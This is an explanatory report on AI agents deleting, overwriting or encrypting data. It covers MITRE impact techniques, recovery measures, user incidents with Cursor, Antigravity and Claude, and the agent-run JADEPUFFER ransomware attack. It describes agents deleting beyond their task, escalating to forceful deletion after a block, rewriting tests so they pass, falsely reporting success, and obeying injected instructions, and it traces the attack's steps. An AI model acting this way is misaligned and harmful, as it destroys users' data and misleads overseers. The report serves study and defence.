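# Ransomware-style and data-destruction actions by AI agents: what counts as impact and how it can be prevented

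## What counts as impact when an AI agent damages data?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud service. The tools act on real files and databases, so an agent can delete, overwrite or encrypt whatever it can reach, by mistake or because someone wants it to. Security specialists use the term *impact* for the resulting harm, which is a loss of availability or integrity of data or systems. Data is available when the people entitled to it can use it, and has integrity when it is complete and free of unauthorised changes.

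This kind of harm predates AI agents. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key, and programs called wipers destroy files outright. Both involve a criminal, but an agent can cause the same damage while working for a user who only wanted some page numbers corrected. A definition of impact that covers both cases has to be based on what happened to the data, not on intent. It should count a loss the same way whether an intruder, a person's mistake or a language model caused it.

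### How an agent comes to change stored data

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it can reach a disk only through another program, called the *harness*. At the start of a task, the harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. One tool may read a file, and another may run any command in a shell, a text interface for operating a computer. The model responds with a tool request, which names a tool and fills in the details. The harness may check this tool request against rules or prompt the user to approve it. If nothing blocks it, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request.

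A *command* is the text that an agent submits for execution, and its *effect* is the resulting change to stored data or to people's access to it. The two can differ greatly in size and appearance. For example, a single line that runs an existing clean-up script can delete ten thousand files without mentioning deletion, because the instructions to delete them are in the script.

How far an agent's actions can reach depends on its privileges. An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by the account it runs under. A harness that a user starts on her laptop runs under her account, as does every program the harness starts, unless somebody has set up a restriction. The system therefore treats the agent's request to delete a folder as it would treat hers. Cloud services similarly grant access rights to whoever presents a valid password, key or token. If a key is stored in a settings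 file on the laptop, an agent that can read the file can use the key too. The open-source assistant OpenClaw, for example, can open files, change documents and run system commands within the permissions its user has set, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*.

An agent keeps these rights even when its task needs only some of them. Correcting page numbers requires permission to change a few documents, but the agent's account may well have permission to delete every document the account's owner has, in which case the agent could delete them all without breaking into anything.

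### What deletion, overwriting, encryption and erasure do

A disk stores data in numbered blocks, and the operating system's file system records each file's name and the blocks that hold its contents. Deleting a file normally removes this record and marks the blocks as free, but the contents remain until the system overwrites them. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that studies computer attacks, ordinary deletion commands often remove only these records, and forensic examiners can then recover the files. Their software reads the blocks directly, looks for leftover records or for the byte patterns that typically begin documents and images, and reassembles the files.

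A deleted file cannot always be recovered. Any new file that the computer saves may overwrite the blocks the deleted file occupied, so specialists advise people to stop using a disk as soon as they notice a loss. Many solid-state drives clear those blocks soon after a deletion, which leaves nothing to recover. Customers of a cloud service have no physical disk to examine and depend on whatever old versions the provider keeps. Desktop systems have a bin that holds deleted files until the user empties it, but the usual deletion commands in a shell bypass the bin.

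Overwriting replaces the old bytes on the disk with new ones, so recovery software cannot bring the old ones back. Many programs, however, save a document by writing a new copy to free blocks and then switching the file's name to that copy. The previous version then survives for a while, like any other deleted file, but it may not be recoverable when someone needs it. Overwriting is also harder to notice than deletion because the file keeps its name and its place in the folder. An automatic backup may then replace the good copy with the damaged one.

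Encryption leaves all of the information on the disk, but in a scrambled form that only the right key can reverse. Modern ciphers commonly use 256-bit keys, which have about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values, so a machine that guessed a trillion trillion keys every second would need on average some 2 × 10^45 years to find the right one. If the encrypting program writes the scrambled version over the original, the original is lost. If it writes a new file and only deletes the old one, an examiner may still find the old blocks on the disk.

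Disk erasure works below the file system. A program with direct access to the disk can overwrite raw blocks regardless of which files they belong to, or it can destroy only the structures the computer needs to start up and find files, such as the master boot record at the beginning of the disk. If it destroys only those structures, the machine looks dead, but most of the contents may still be there, and a specialist can sometimes rebuild what is missing. If the program has overwritten the contents too, they can be restored only from a copy kept elsewhere.

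### The Impact tactic in ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that defenders use as a common vocabulary. In it, a *tactic* is an attacker's goal and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Impact is one of the tactics, and MITRE defines it as the techniques attackers use to "disrupt availability or compromise integrity" by tampering with an organisation's processes. Data theft alone does not count as impact, because copying a customer database breaches its confidentiality but leaves the owner's copy complete and working. MITRE notes, however, that attackers may use impact techniques to cover up a breach of confidentiality.

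MITRE lists fifteen techniques under Impact, five of which are relevant here. Several of the others, such as flooding a website with traffic or hijacking someone's computing power, have little to do with stored data.

*Data Destruction* covers destroying files on one machine or across a network, typically by overwriting them so that forensic methods can't recover them. In the cloud, an attacker can also destroy data without deleting it directly. Storage services let customers set lifecycle rules that automatically delete objects once they reach a certain age, and an attacker who rewrites such a rule can make the service empty a whole storage container.

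In *Disk Wipe*, the attacker targets sections of the raw disk or its logical structure, rather than the individual files targeted in Data Destruction. In *Data Encrypted for Impact*, the data stays on the disk but the victim can no longer read it. According to MITRE, attackers do this to extort money for the key or to make the data permanently inaccessible, which is the result whenever nobody saves or transmits the key.

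Unlike the other techniques, *Inhibit System Recovery* need not harm anything that people work with. The attacker deletes backups or turns off the services that would repair a damaged system. This may go unnoticed for months on its own, but combined with any of the other techniques, it turns an interruption into a permanent loss.

*Data Manipulation* is an attack on data integrity. The attacker inserts, deletes or alters data in storage, in transit between systems, or as a program displays it, to influence a decision or hide something. Files still open and systems still run, but some of the data is false. Restoring from a backup is easy enough once someone knows that the data was changed and which date to restore from.

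All of these entries describe actions by an adversary. The closest match for agents is *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, from ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems. It also describes an adversary, who uses an agent's tool that can change data. An agent that deletes its own user's files by mistake causes exactly the outcome described in *Data Destruction*, but neither entry covers it because there is no adversary.

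Whether an attack or an agent's error destroyed the data matters a good deal for defence, even though the damage to the data is the same. A stolen password or an unfamiliar program may reveal an intruder, but an agent doing its user's task under its user's account produces no such sign. An attacker looks for the data whose loss will hurt most, and often for the backups as well, while an error affects whatever the agent was working on, which may be a scratch folder or the only copy of a thesis. An extortionist has some interest in keeping the data recoverable because he is selling its return, whereas an error leaves nobody to pay. However, after an error there is usually nobody trying to hide the damage, and a user who learns of a deletion within the hour has a much better chance of recovering the data than one who finds out a month later.

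The same change of view applies to backups. An agent told to free up disk space could delete old snapshots (saved states of data that a system can return to) because they are large and no program has opened them recently. The owner would then be in the same position as after Inhibit System Recovery, even though no attacker was involved.

### Four ways to measure the damage

The severity of an incident depends on how much data it affects, whether anyone can get the data back, how old the best surviving copy is, and how long the repair takes.

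The amount of data affected is the easiest measure of impact to state and probably the least informative. The number of files or gigabytes is a poor guide to the data's value, since a program may be able to regenerate fifty thousand temporary files in a minute, while a single document may hold a year's work. The hours people would need to recreate the data are a better measure, though harder to establish. The amount also depends on whether one counts the data changed or all the data affected. If someone deletes the key to an encrypted archive, only a few dozen bytes change on the disk, but the entire archive is affected.

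Whether anyone can recover the data depends on what the operation did to the stored bytes and on what other copies exist. A drive that mirrors another drive protects against a hardware fault, but it also mirrors every deletion within moments. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* makes the same distinction for RAID, a common way of spreading data over several drives so that it survives when one of them breaks: an accidental deletion is a different problem. A backup has to keep earlier states, and it should be out of reach of whoever or whatever destroys the original. (A later section explains how administrators keep backups independent in this way.)

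In standard terms, the *recovery point* is the moment of the latest usable copy, and everything written between that moment and the damage is lost. The *recovery time* is the time from the damage until people can use the data again. With one backup every 24 hours and damage at a random moment, the loss averages 12 hours of work and can reach 24.

Estimates of how much data can be recovered tend to go wrong when they treat every intact backup as usable. Suppose a company backs up its data every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. An agent overwrites a spreadsheet with wrong values, and an accountant notices 40 days later. All thirty backups are intact, but they all contain the wrong values. The last good copy expired ten days earlier, so the company has no usable backup to restore. Silent damage to data integrity can therefore do more harm than a deletion that everybody notices at once.

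Data transfer speed limits how quickly a system can be restored. Moving 10 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, and finding and checking the right copy adds to that. The recovery point and the recovery time vary independently. A system may have a copy from one minute before the damage but need three days to restore it, or it may be running again within minutes on data from last month. Organisations usually set a target for each (the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective), but only a test restore can verify that they can meet these targets.

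### Encryption without a key is destruction

Encrypting data is milder than deleting it only while a copy of the key exists. Once the last copy is gone, the encrypted data is still there, but it is as useless to its owner as random bytes.

Organisations can dispose of encrypted data by destroying the key and leaving the scrambled contents on the drive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises this method, called cryptographic erase, in its guidance on disposing of storage media. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a medium infeasible for a given level of effort. When NIST (2025) released the final version that September, it described cryptographic erase as commonly used across all encrypted media and added guidance on how to destroy the keys properly. This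 is the intended result for a company discarding old drives, but a total loss for one whose only copy of the data was on the drive.

A ransomware attack counts as recoverable only if someone has kept the key and is willing and able to hand it over. A program can generate a key in working memory, encrypt everything in reach and exit without saving the key anywhere. After that, not even the attacker can undo the encryption, and paying the ransom won't recover the data. This is why the lost key in the JADEPUFFER attack, discussed in a later section, matters so much. The same thing can happen without an attacker. If an agent follows an instruction to encrypt a database and leaves the key in a temporary folder that the system clears overnight, it has destroyed the database by the next morning unless there is another copy.

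### Two cases: lecture notes and a television season

In November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, wrote on social media that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and had then gone to lunch. He returned to a message saying that the agent had deleted his final syllabus for the autumn 2026 course and a whole series of class notes "by accident, and they are not restored", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The agent had found one wrong page reference but had not yet edited the notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the reference should have been to page 484 instead of page 485.

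Baude restored all his documents from Dropbox, the online storage service he used, which keeps earlier versions of files. The incident still counts as impact because he was without his syllabus for some time, but there was no further damage. The evidence consists of his own account and a screenshot of the conversation, neither of which identifies the model version. The agent later said it had acted out of "carelessness", but this does not explain the cause, because a model generates such a statement in the same way as any other text. The statement is no substitute for a record of the commands that ran.

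The agent asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox himself or whether it should try again from the browser pane. If that browser was signed in to his Dropbox account, the agent could reach the old versions too. In that case, the version history saved his files but was not an independent backup in the strict sense, which is a copy that cannot be altered or deleted with the credentials that can destroy the original.

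The other case began with a newspaper report on 14 October 2026. The finished edit of the new season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series that Mastiff produces for the broadcaster TV4, had disappeared about five weeks before the premiere. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edited material and that the agent had deleted the entire project beyond recovery, according to Örn's (2026) summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. The newspaper also reported that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to work on the replacement, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

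TV4 disputes the agent's role. Its statements changed during that first day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, that most production companies now use AI in their work, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At around three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI. Digital Trends interpreted Lindqvist's remarks as not ruling out all AI involvement. By 19 October, TV4 attributed the loss to human error and denied that any AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality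 TV series*.

Neither side has offered much evidence that an outsider could check. *Aftonbladet* relies on anonymous sources, and TV4, which has an obvious interest in how the story looks, has kept the details of its investigation private. The case is therefore not a confirmed deletion by an agent. Both sides agree, however, that the edit was deleted and the backup failed, and these are the facts that matter for assessing impact.

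| | Baude's lecture notes | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|
| Data affected | A current syllabus and a series of class notes | The finished edit of a season, several hundred days of work |
| Recovery | Complete, from Dropbox's version history | None for the edit; the raw footage survived |
| Recovery point | The last version that Dropbox had kept | The raw footage, before any editing |
| Recovery time | Not reported | Premiere moved from 22 November 2026 to 2027, with no date set |
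| Cause | An agent's error, by its own message and Baude's account | An agent according to *Aftonbladet*'s sources; human error according to TV4 |

The recovery point was the raw footage, which is why Lindqvist could say that losing the edit was no problem, apart from the time. In a sense she was right, since the team can make the programme again. But the footage dates from before the editing, so going back to it recovers none of the editors' work. Snapshots or a version history on the server could have moved the recovery point to the day or the hour before the loss. Tom's Hardware mentions both, along with forensic recovery, as possible ways to restore the edit, but could not say whether any of them was available to Mastiff.

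The two incidents differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. For example, a season of edited video, unlike a few documents, does not fit easily into an ordinary online storage account. Still, it is easy to imagine the outcomes reversed. If Dropbox had kept no old versions, Baude would have spent weeks reconstructing his notes because a page number was off by one. If Mastiff's backup had worked, the deletion would have delayed the production by perhaps a few days, and hardly anyone outside the company would have heard of it. Neither alternative depends on how the deletion came about.

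### Three routes to the same outcome

The cause does matter for prevention, and there are three ways in which an agent can come to destroy data.

In an agent's error, both the user and the agent's developer want the data to survive. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, such errors happen when the agent misreads an instruction, misjudges what a command will do, or tries to get round an obstacle when it should have stopped. The agent acts with its user's full rights, so nobody has to defeat a security measure. Baude's case was an error of this kind.

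Attackers can also run their own agents. They choose the model, write the instructions and control the harness, so they can switch off any approval step. The agent starts without access to the target, so it must first find a weakness or obtain credentials, and defenders have a chance to notice it while it does so. Once inside, it has the same rights as the compromised account.

In the remaining route, an attacker gives instructions to the victim's own agent by placing text where the agent's tools will pick it up. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes this method. The text may sit in a document that is likely to turn up in common searches, and it may contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions written for the model to follow. Later the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent files. A tool fetches the document, and the harness adds its contents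 to the same stream of text that carries the user's request. The model cannot reliably tell which sentences come from the user and which come from the attacker. If it follows the attacker's instructions, the harness runs the resulting commands under the user's account, so the attacker can destroy the data without logging in.

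## How do agents destroy data by mistake?

Users who lose files through an agent's error often describe what happened on a public forum or in the developer's list of bug reports. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, used 290 such public reports for the first systematic study of how agents misuse their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run every command without asking.)

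The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. Others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), the US government's catalogue of security flaws. They concern 13 harnesses, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61), Cursor (37), Google's Gemini (32) and Microsoft's Copilot (28). The researchers left out repeat reports of the same event and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

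The study classed 158 reports as incidents, meaning that the harm is confirmed. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws without a demonstrated impact. The study's impact figures combine the 207 incidents and exploits, so almost a quarter of those cases are demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate collection of 487 records, classifies the two separately. It counts the deletion of a live database by a coding agent at Replit in July 2025 as real harm. It counts an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data only as a demonstration, because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

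Zhong and colleagues first analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. In describing their method, they don't report how often the agent's labels matched theirs. The check for duplicates also seems to have missed at least one, since two entries appear to describe the same deletion of a D: drive by Google's Antigravity. One extra entry barely changes the percentages, but reports don't match faults or affected users one to one. Three entries concern the same faulty version of a harness called Cline, while a single entry about Codex mentions at least eight other users with the same problem.

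### What happened to the files

The percentages below leave out reports that don't give the relevant information.

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or wrongly wrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where | Outside the project 42% (system files 15%, users' files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| What the agent did next | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, admitted the harm and apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
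| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Total loss 23%, partial loss 17%, recoverable with substantial effort 29%, easily recoverable 31% |

Leaked secrets are a breach of confidentiality, so they fall outside impact as MITRE defines it. Among the remaining cases in this collection, overwriting a file's contents is slightly more common than deletion (about 53% versus 47%), though deleted drives get more news coverage.

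Overwriting often starts with an ordinary edit. Some harnesses give the model a tool that replaces a whole file. If the model has read only the first part of a long document and writes that part back with a small correction, the rest of the document is lost. The model may also write a short placeholder where unchanged code should be, and the harness saves the placeholder in place of the code.

Running steps in the wrong order can do the same damage. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user describes a command that was meant to change about 54 files of program code. It opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file at once. The command then had nothing to read or change, and saved almost nothing back. The agent had reported a successful build, which tests whether the code still forms a working program, but the build had run before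 the damage. The undo function had no visible effect, so the user went back to an older version and lost the work done since then.

An agent often carries on after such damage because it receives no sign of it. The model learns what a command did only from the text that the harness returns, and most deletion commands print nothing when they succeed. Deleting the wrong folder can therefore look the same to the model as deleting the right one. In one of the study's cases, the agent said that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file's contents. The researchers describe the false claims in 11% of cases as lying, but a false report doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

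Many ordinary tasks require an agent to work outside the project folder. For example, programs keep their settings in the user's home folder, and installers write to folders that several projects share. An agent with access to these folders may damage files unrelated to its task.

Data was not fully recovered in 40% of cases, and that share depends heavily on the habits of the people affected. Programmers commonly use Git, which records a version of the project each time they "commit" their changes. Git can restore a committed file in seconds, but it has no copy of the work done since the last commit, and usually none of the family photographs on the same drive. One Codex user lost a 2,200-line file and recovered it from an offline backup.

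### Wrong goal, wrong scope, wrong command

Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of the 290 reports to a wrong action by the model. They also count ignored instructions and failures of filters, sandboxes and approval prompts, which later sections cover. They distinguish three kinds of wrong action, and some reports fall under more than one.

In 76 reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's. Claude Code was supposed to archive files that fitted no category while reorganising folders, but it deleted them, and years of teaching resources were lost. Copilot deleted a folder that a user had wanted to rename, and the user lost a full day's work. In other cases, an agent whose code failed its tests changed the tests until they passed instead of fixing the code. This loses no files, but it damages integrity because the test results mislead the developer.

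In 50 reports, the agent took the right kind of action but applied it to too much. One user asked Copilot to delete the files Copilot had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. A file's name and contents may not show whether an agent created it. In a long session, the model's input may no longer include the record of its earlier actions.

In 27 reports, some of which also fall under the other two kinds, the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). Unix-style shells treat a tilde as the user's home folder unless the command marks it as plain text. The agent's command didn't, so it deleted the home folder.

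These labels describe how the action differed from the request but don't explain why the model took it. Some cases are also hard to classify. Anthropic's Cowork destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents by copying them and then deleting the originals, which is a reasonable way to move files. But the files were empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too. Comparing the sizes of the copies and the documents would have revealed the problem before the deletion.

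### How a quoting error empties a drive

A file's path lists the folders that lead to it, starting from the top of the drive. Most instructions cause an error when part of them is missing, but a path that loses its end is still valid and points to a larger folder. If the target is D:\Photos\cache and both folder names are lost, the path points to the whole of drive D.

On Windows, a path can be lost when one shell passes a command to another. Agents sometimes use PowerShell to start the older Command Prompt and give it a second command to run. The second command is in quotation marks, and any path in it that contains spaces needs its own pair, because shells separate the parts of a command at spaces. In many programming languages, a backslash before an inner quotation mark makes the mark part of the text, but PowerShell treats the mark as the end of the text. The backslash can then be all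 that remains of the path, and Command Prompt receives a command to delete everything from the top of the current drive down.

A Cursor employee briefly gave this explanation in the forum thread *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, and called the problem "a known class of bugs". The two shells interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, so the path can be cut down to the top-level folder of the drive, and an option in the command turns off the usual confirmation prompt. The user in that thread recovered 250 gigabytes with a recovery program, but most of the files were corrupted.

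The best evidence comes from a user who saved Cursor's logs before he reinstalled Windows. According to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, he asked the agent in June 2026 to move a folder from his desktop to the D: drive. The agent moved it, then tried to remove the empty folder left behind. The description it attached to the command mentioned only that folder, but the command deleted about 200 gigabytes from the C: drive. This time the model did get a sign of the damage, because Windows returned a long list of protected files that it had blocked from deletion. The model's next reasoning step included both that it had deleted the top of the C: drive by mistake and that the move had been successful. Cursor's staff confirmed that the report matched behaviour they already knew about.

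*Cursor Deleted my D Drive* describes a case in which a January 2026 version of Cursor was meant to delete only a stray folder with a two-letter name. The user lost more than 350 gigabytes, spent over 15 hours on recovery and eventually gave up on 19 days of work that wasn't in any repository. He had turned on two settings meant to protect files, but they covered only Cursor's built-in tools, not shell commands.

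A failed deletion can also lead the agent to try a more dangerous one. The user in *Agent wiped D* had asked the agent to remove a program it had downloaded earlier. The program was still running, so Windows blocked the deletion of its files. The agent then tried the more forceful command through both shells, and about 80 gigabytes disappeared from the D: drive. Cursor had reached version 3.17.21 by then, and its staff were still tracking the bug and could give no date for a fix.

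### The Antigravity deletion of November 2025

A quoting error may also have caused a better-known case, but nobody has confirmed it. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the event to 27 November 2025. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), a photographer and graphic designer from Greece wanted a program that would sort his photographs into folders by rating. He was using Antigravity, Google's coding platform, in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, when he found his D: drive empty. The agent reported that its command to clear the project's cache (temporary files that a program can rebuild) seemed to have targeted the top level of the drive by mistake. The files had bypassed the Recycle Bin and he couldn't recover them, but he had backups of most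 of them on another drive.

Google told The Register only that it was aware of the report and was investigating. How-To Geek's article, which the AI Incident Database also carries, attributes the incident to an error in reading the path, but this rests on logs that the AI itself had reviewed. Zhong and colleagues list the case as a quote-handling bug and cite the user's own post. The Cursor threads make that plausible because they describe a very similar task and result. The AI Incident Database gives the command as one aimed directly at the top of drive D:, but only the original command log could show whether the agent submitted that text or someone reconstructed it from the result. If the agent submitted it, the path was already wrong before any shell read it, but if it is a reconstruction, a quoting error is still possible.

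One summary also made the case sound worse than it was. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, describes the result as "irreversible data loss" in its AI-generated summary. The deleted copies could not be recovered, but most of the data survived, and a researcher who used only the summary would probably record a total loss.

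### A security company's count of 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, offer a larger collection. They work for Cyera, which sells data-protection software and so has a commercial interest in the problem. They gathered 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 clean the data, pick out the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

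The numbers are hard to check. The report describes the 188 cases in one place as those without an attacker and in another as those that involved companies' production systems (the ones in actual use), which isn't the same thing. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in all. Some cases may count in two categories, but the report doesn't say so. It also doesn't state how often the reviewers disagreed with the model.

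Of the 137 incidents in the real-world damage category, 65 involve deletion or the destruction of code, including the loss of the PocketOS database, discussed in a later section. Another 23 are silent integrity failures, such as invented records that an agent passed off as real. The rest of the category includes runaway bills and stranded robotaxis, so the figure of 188 is not a count of data losses. Adding it to the 158 incidents that Zhong and colleagues found could count some events twice, because both teams drew on bug reports for Claude Code.

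Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents in companies. Their explanation is reasonable, but public attention to such failures may also have grown, which would increase reports even if agents had become no more dangerous.

### Why these collections give no rates

Neither collection counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so neither shows how likely an agent is to destroy data. If people ran ten million sessions during the period of the Zhong study, its 158 incidents would amount to one loss in about 63,000 sessions. But if only one loss in a thousand reaches a public website, the 158 reports would represent 158,000 losses, or one in about 63 sessions, and the published evidence fits both rates equally well.

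For the same reason, the figures can't be used to rank products. Claude Code has 97 reports and Cursor has 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users more inclined to file issues on GitHub, where most of the reports come from. The figures also can't show whether agents lose data more often than people doing the same work, since nobody counted mistakes made by people.

The share of permanent losses is also uncertain, because people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. Imagine 1,000 losses, of which 100 are permanent. If half of the people with a permanent loss report it, but only one in a hundred of the others do, a researcher will find 50 permanent losses and nine recoverable ones. About 85% of the reported losses are then permanent, compared with 10% of all losses. The 40% in the Zhong study may be too high for this reason. Silent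 damage biases the figures in the opposite direction. Users who never notice that a spreadsheet has changed can't report it, so the finding that 83% noticed at once is weak evidence of how visible such errors usually are. Halamish and Tokarev also expect heavy under-reporting by companies, which can often repair the damage without telling anyone.

Many accounts come from only one party. In *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*, for example, a user blames another drive deletion on a misread path, without confirmation from Google. The agent's own account is weak evidence, even about whether the data is gone. The Register reports that after the Replit deletion, the platform said it couldn't restore the database, but the customer restored it with a rollback.

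A single well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible, as the logs from June 2026 do for the quoting error. To estimate how common the error is, a developer would need complete records of what its agents delete. Cursor keeps a table of files deleted by AI, but the user who saved those logs found that it didn't include the loss of his C: drive. The table covers only deletions made with the built-in tool inside Git projects, and Cursor's staff confirmed that it misses those made through the shell.

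## Have attackers used AI agents to encrypt or destroy data?

Criminals have used language models for extortion since at least 2025, but in most documented cases either a person did the encrypting or nobody encrypted or destroyed anything. The clearest exception is JADEPUFFER, a June 2026 attack in which an agent seems to have encrypted one part of an organisation's data and deleted other parts. Almost everything known about it comes from one security company, Sysdig.

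### Forerunners in 2025

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. It was a laboratory prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study called *Ransomware 3.0*. The researchers had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code, and ESET's analysts found it there. No known attack has used it.

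PromptLock uses a language model to write its code for finding and encrypting files during the attack, while ordinary ransomware already contains that code. According to SonicWall, another security company, PromptLock sends a description of each stage to gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and runs the resulting scripts in memory. Only one machine in the network has to be powerful enough to run the model. The scripts can differ between runs, so a virus scanner has little fixed code to recognise. The New York researchers estimated that a complete run would cost about 70 US cents at commercial prices for a leading model.

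Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and steal their data. He threatened to publish the data unless he was paid, and some of his demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code helped him choose which data to take and how much money to demand, but he led the campaign. He did not encrypt the data, so the attack was theft and extortion but not impact as MITRE defines it.

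The same report describes a seller in the United Kingdom who developed ransomware with Claude's help and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, leaving buyers to carry out any attacks. Anthropic judged that he could not have built the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without the model.

The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 involved a victim's own agent. An outsider added an instruction to the public source code of the Amazon Q coding assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The instruction was for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it to customers in version 1.84.0. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the added code did no damage because a syntax error prevented it from running.

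### JADEPUFFER stage by stage

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, is Sysdig's account of the attack. Clark, who directs threat research at the company, uses the name JADEPUFFER for the attacker. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. Older versions have a known flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without a password. Langflow's developers had fixed it in April 2025, more than a year earlier, as The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out.

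The agent searched this server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to cloud and AI services. It copied Langflow's own database and looked for other machines on the internal network. It opened one file store using the store's default password. It also set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes to maintain access.

The real target was a separate server, also reachable from the internet, that ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores the settings other programs need to find and connect to each other. The agent logged in to the database with the password of its most powerful account and gave itself an administrator account in Nacos. It spent about eight minutes testing whether it could use the database to get into the machine hosting it, then removed its test data and began the destruction.

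The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items using a function built into the database. File-monitoring tools may not detect this. It then deleted the original table and the table that held earlier versions of the settings, and created a new table with a ransom demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Services can stop working without such settings, even if their own data is intact.

The agent then deleted whole databases, some of which, judging by their names, held customer and user records. A comment in its code described the data as already copied to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. If the comment was false, those databases were destroyed, and no decryption key could have restored them.

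No key would have been available anyway, because the agent's script generated a random one and displayed it once, but neither saved it nor sent it to the attacker. The consultancy NCC Group said it was unclear whether this was intentional, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). The ransom note is not evidence either way, because an extortionist only needs the victim to believe that a key exists.

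Clark calls the configurations unrecoverable even if the victim pays, which may be slightly too strong. The script had to include the key in the command it sent to the database, so a database server that logs complete commands could have kept a copy of the key. The victim may also have had a backup, but no public information shows whether it did.

### Testing the evidence for autonomy

Clark says a language model ran the operation from end to end. To support that claim, the evidence has to rule out a person typing the commands, a script prepared in advance, and a person copying text between a chatbot and the target.

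His first evidence is the comments in the attacker's code. The payloads (pieces of code sent to the target to run) were full of plain-English comments explaining why each step was worth taking and which databases would bring the best return. Language models routinely comment even one-line commands that will be used once, which people rarely do. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but it doesn't show who decided to run it, because code that a person copied from a chatbot would contain the same comments.

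The timing of the commands is more informative. Clark gives the exact times of what happened after the agent's first attempt to create an administrator account in Nacos went wrong.

| Time (UTC) | Action |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Creates the account |
| 19:34:36 | Tries to log in and fails |
| 19:34:48 | Tries a default password and prepares a new one |
| 19:35:07 | Deletes the faulty account and creates it again by a different method |
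| 19:35:18 | Logs in successfully |

The correction came 31 seconds after the failed login and consisted of 15 lines of code. Hardly anyone could read the result, work out the cause and type that much in that time. A prepared script can retry within a second, but only in ways its author anticipated, and this code addressed the specific fault. Clark reports similar corrections elsewhere. For example, when one database could not be deleted because other data depended on it, the next payload dealt with that dependency. Someone pasting text between two windows could perhaps have kept up with gaps of 12 and 19 seconds for a minute, but probably not for a whole attack.

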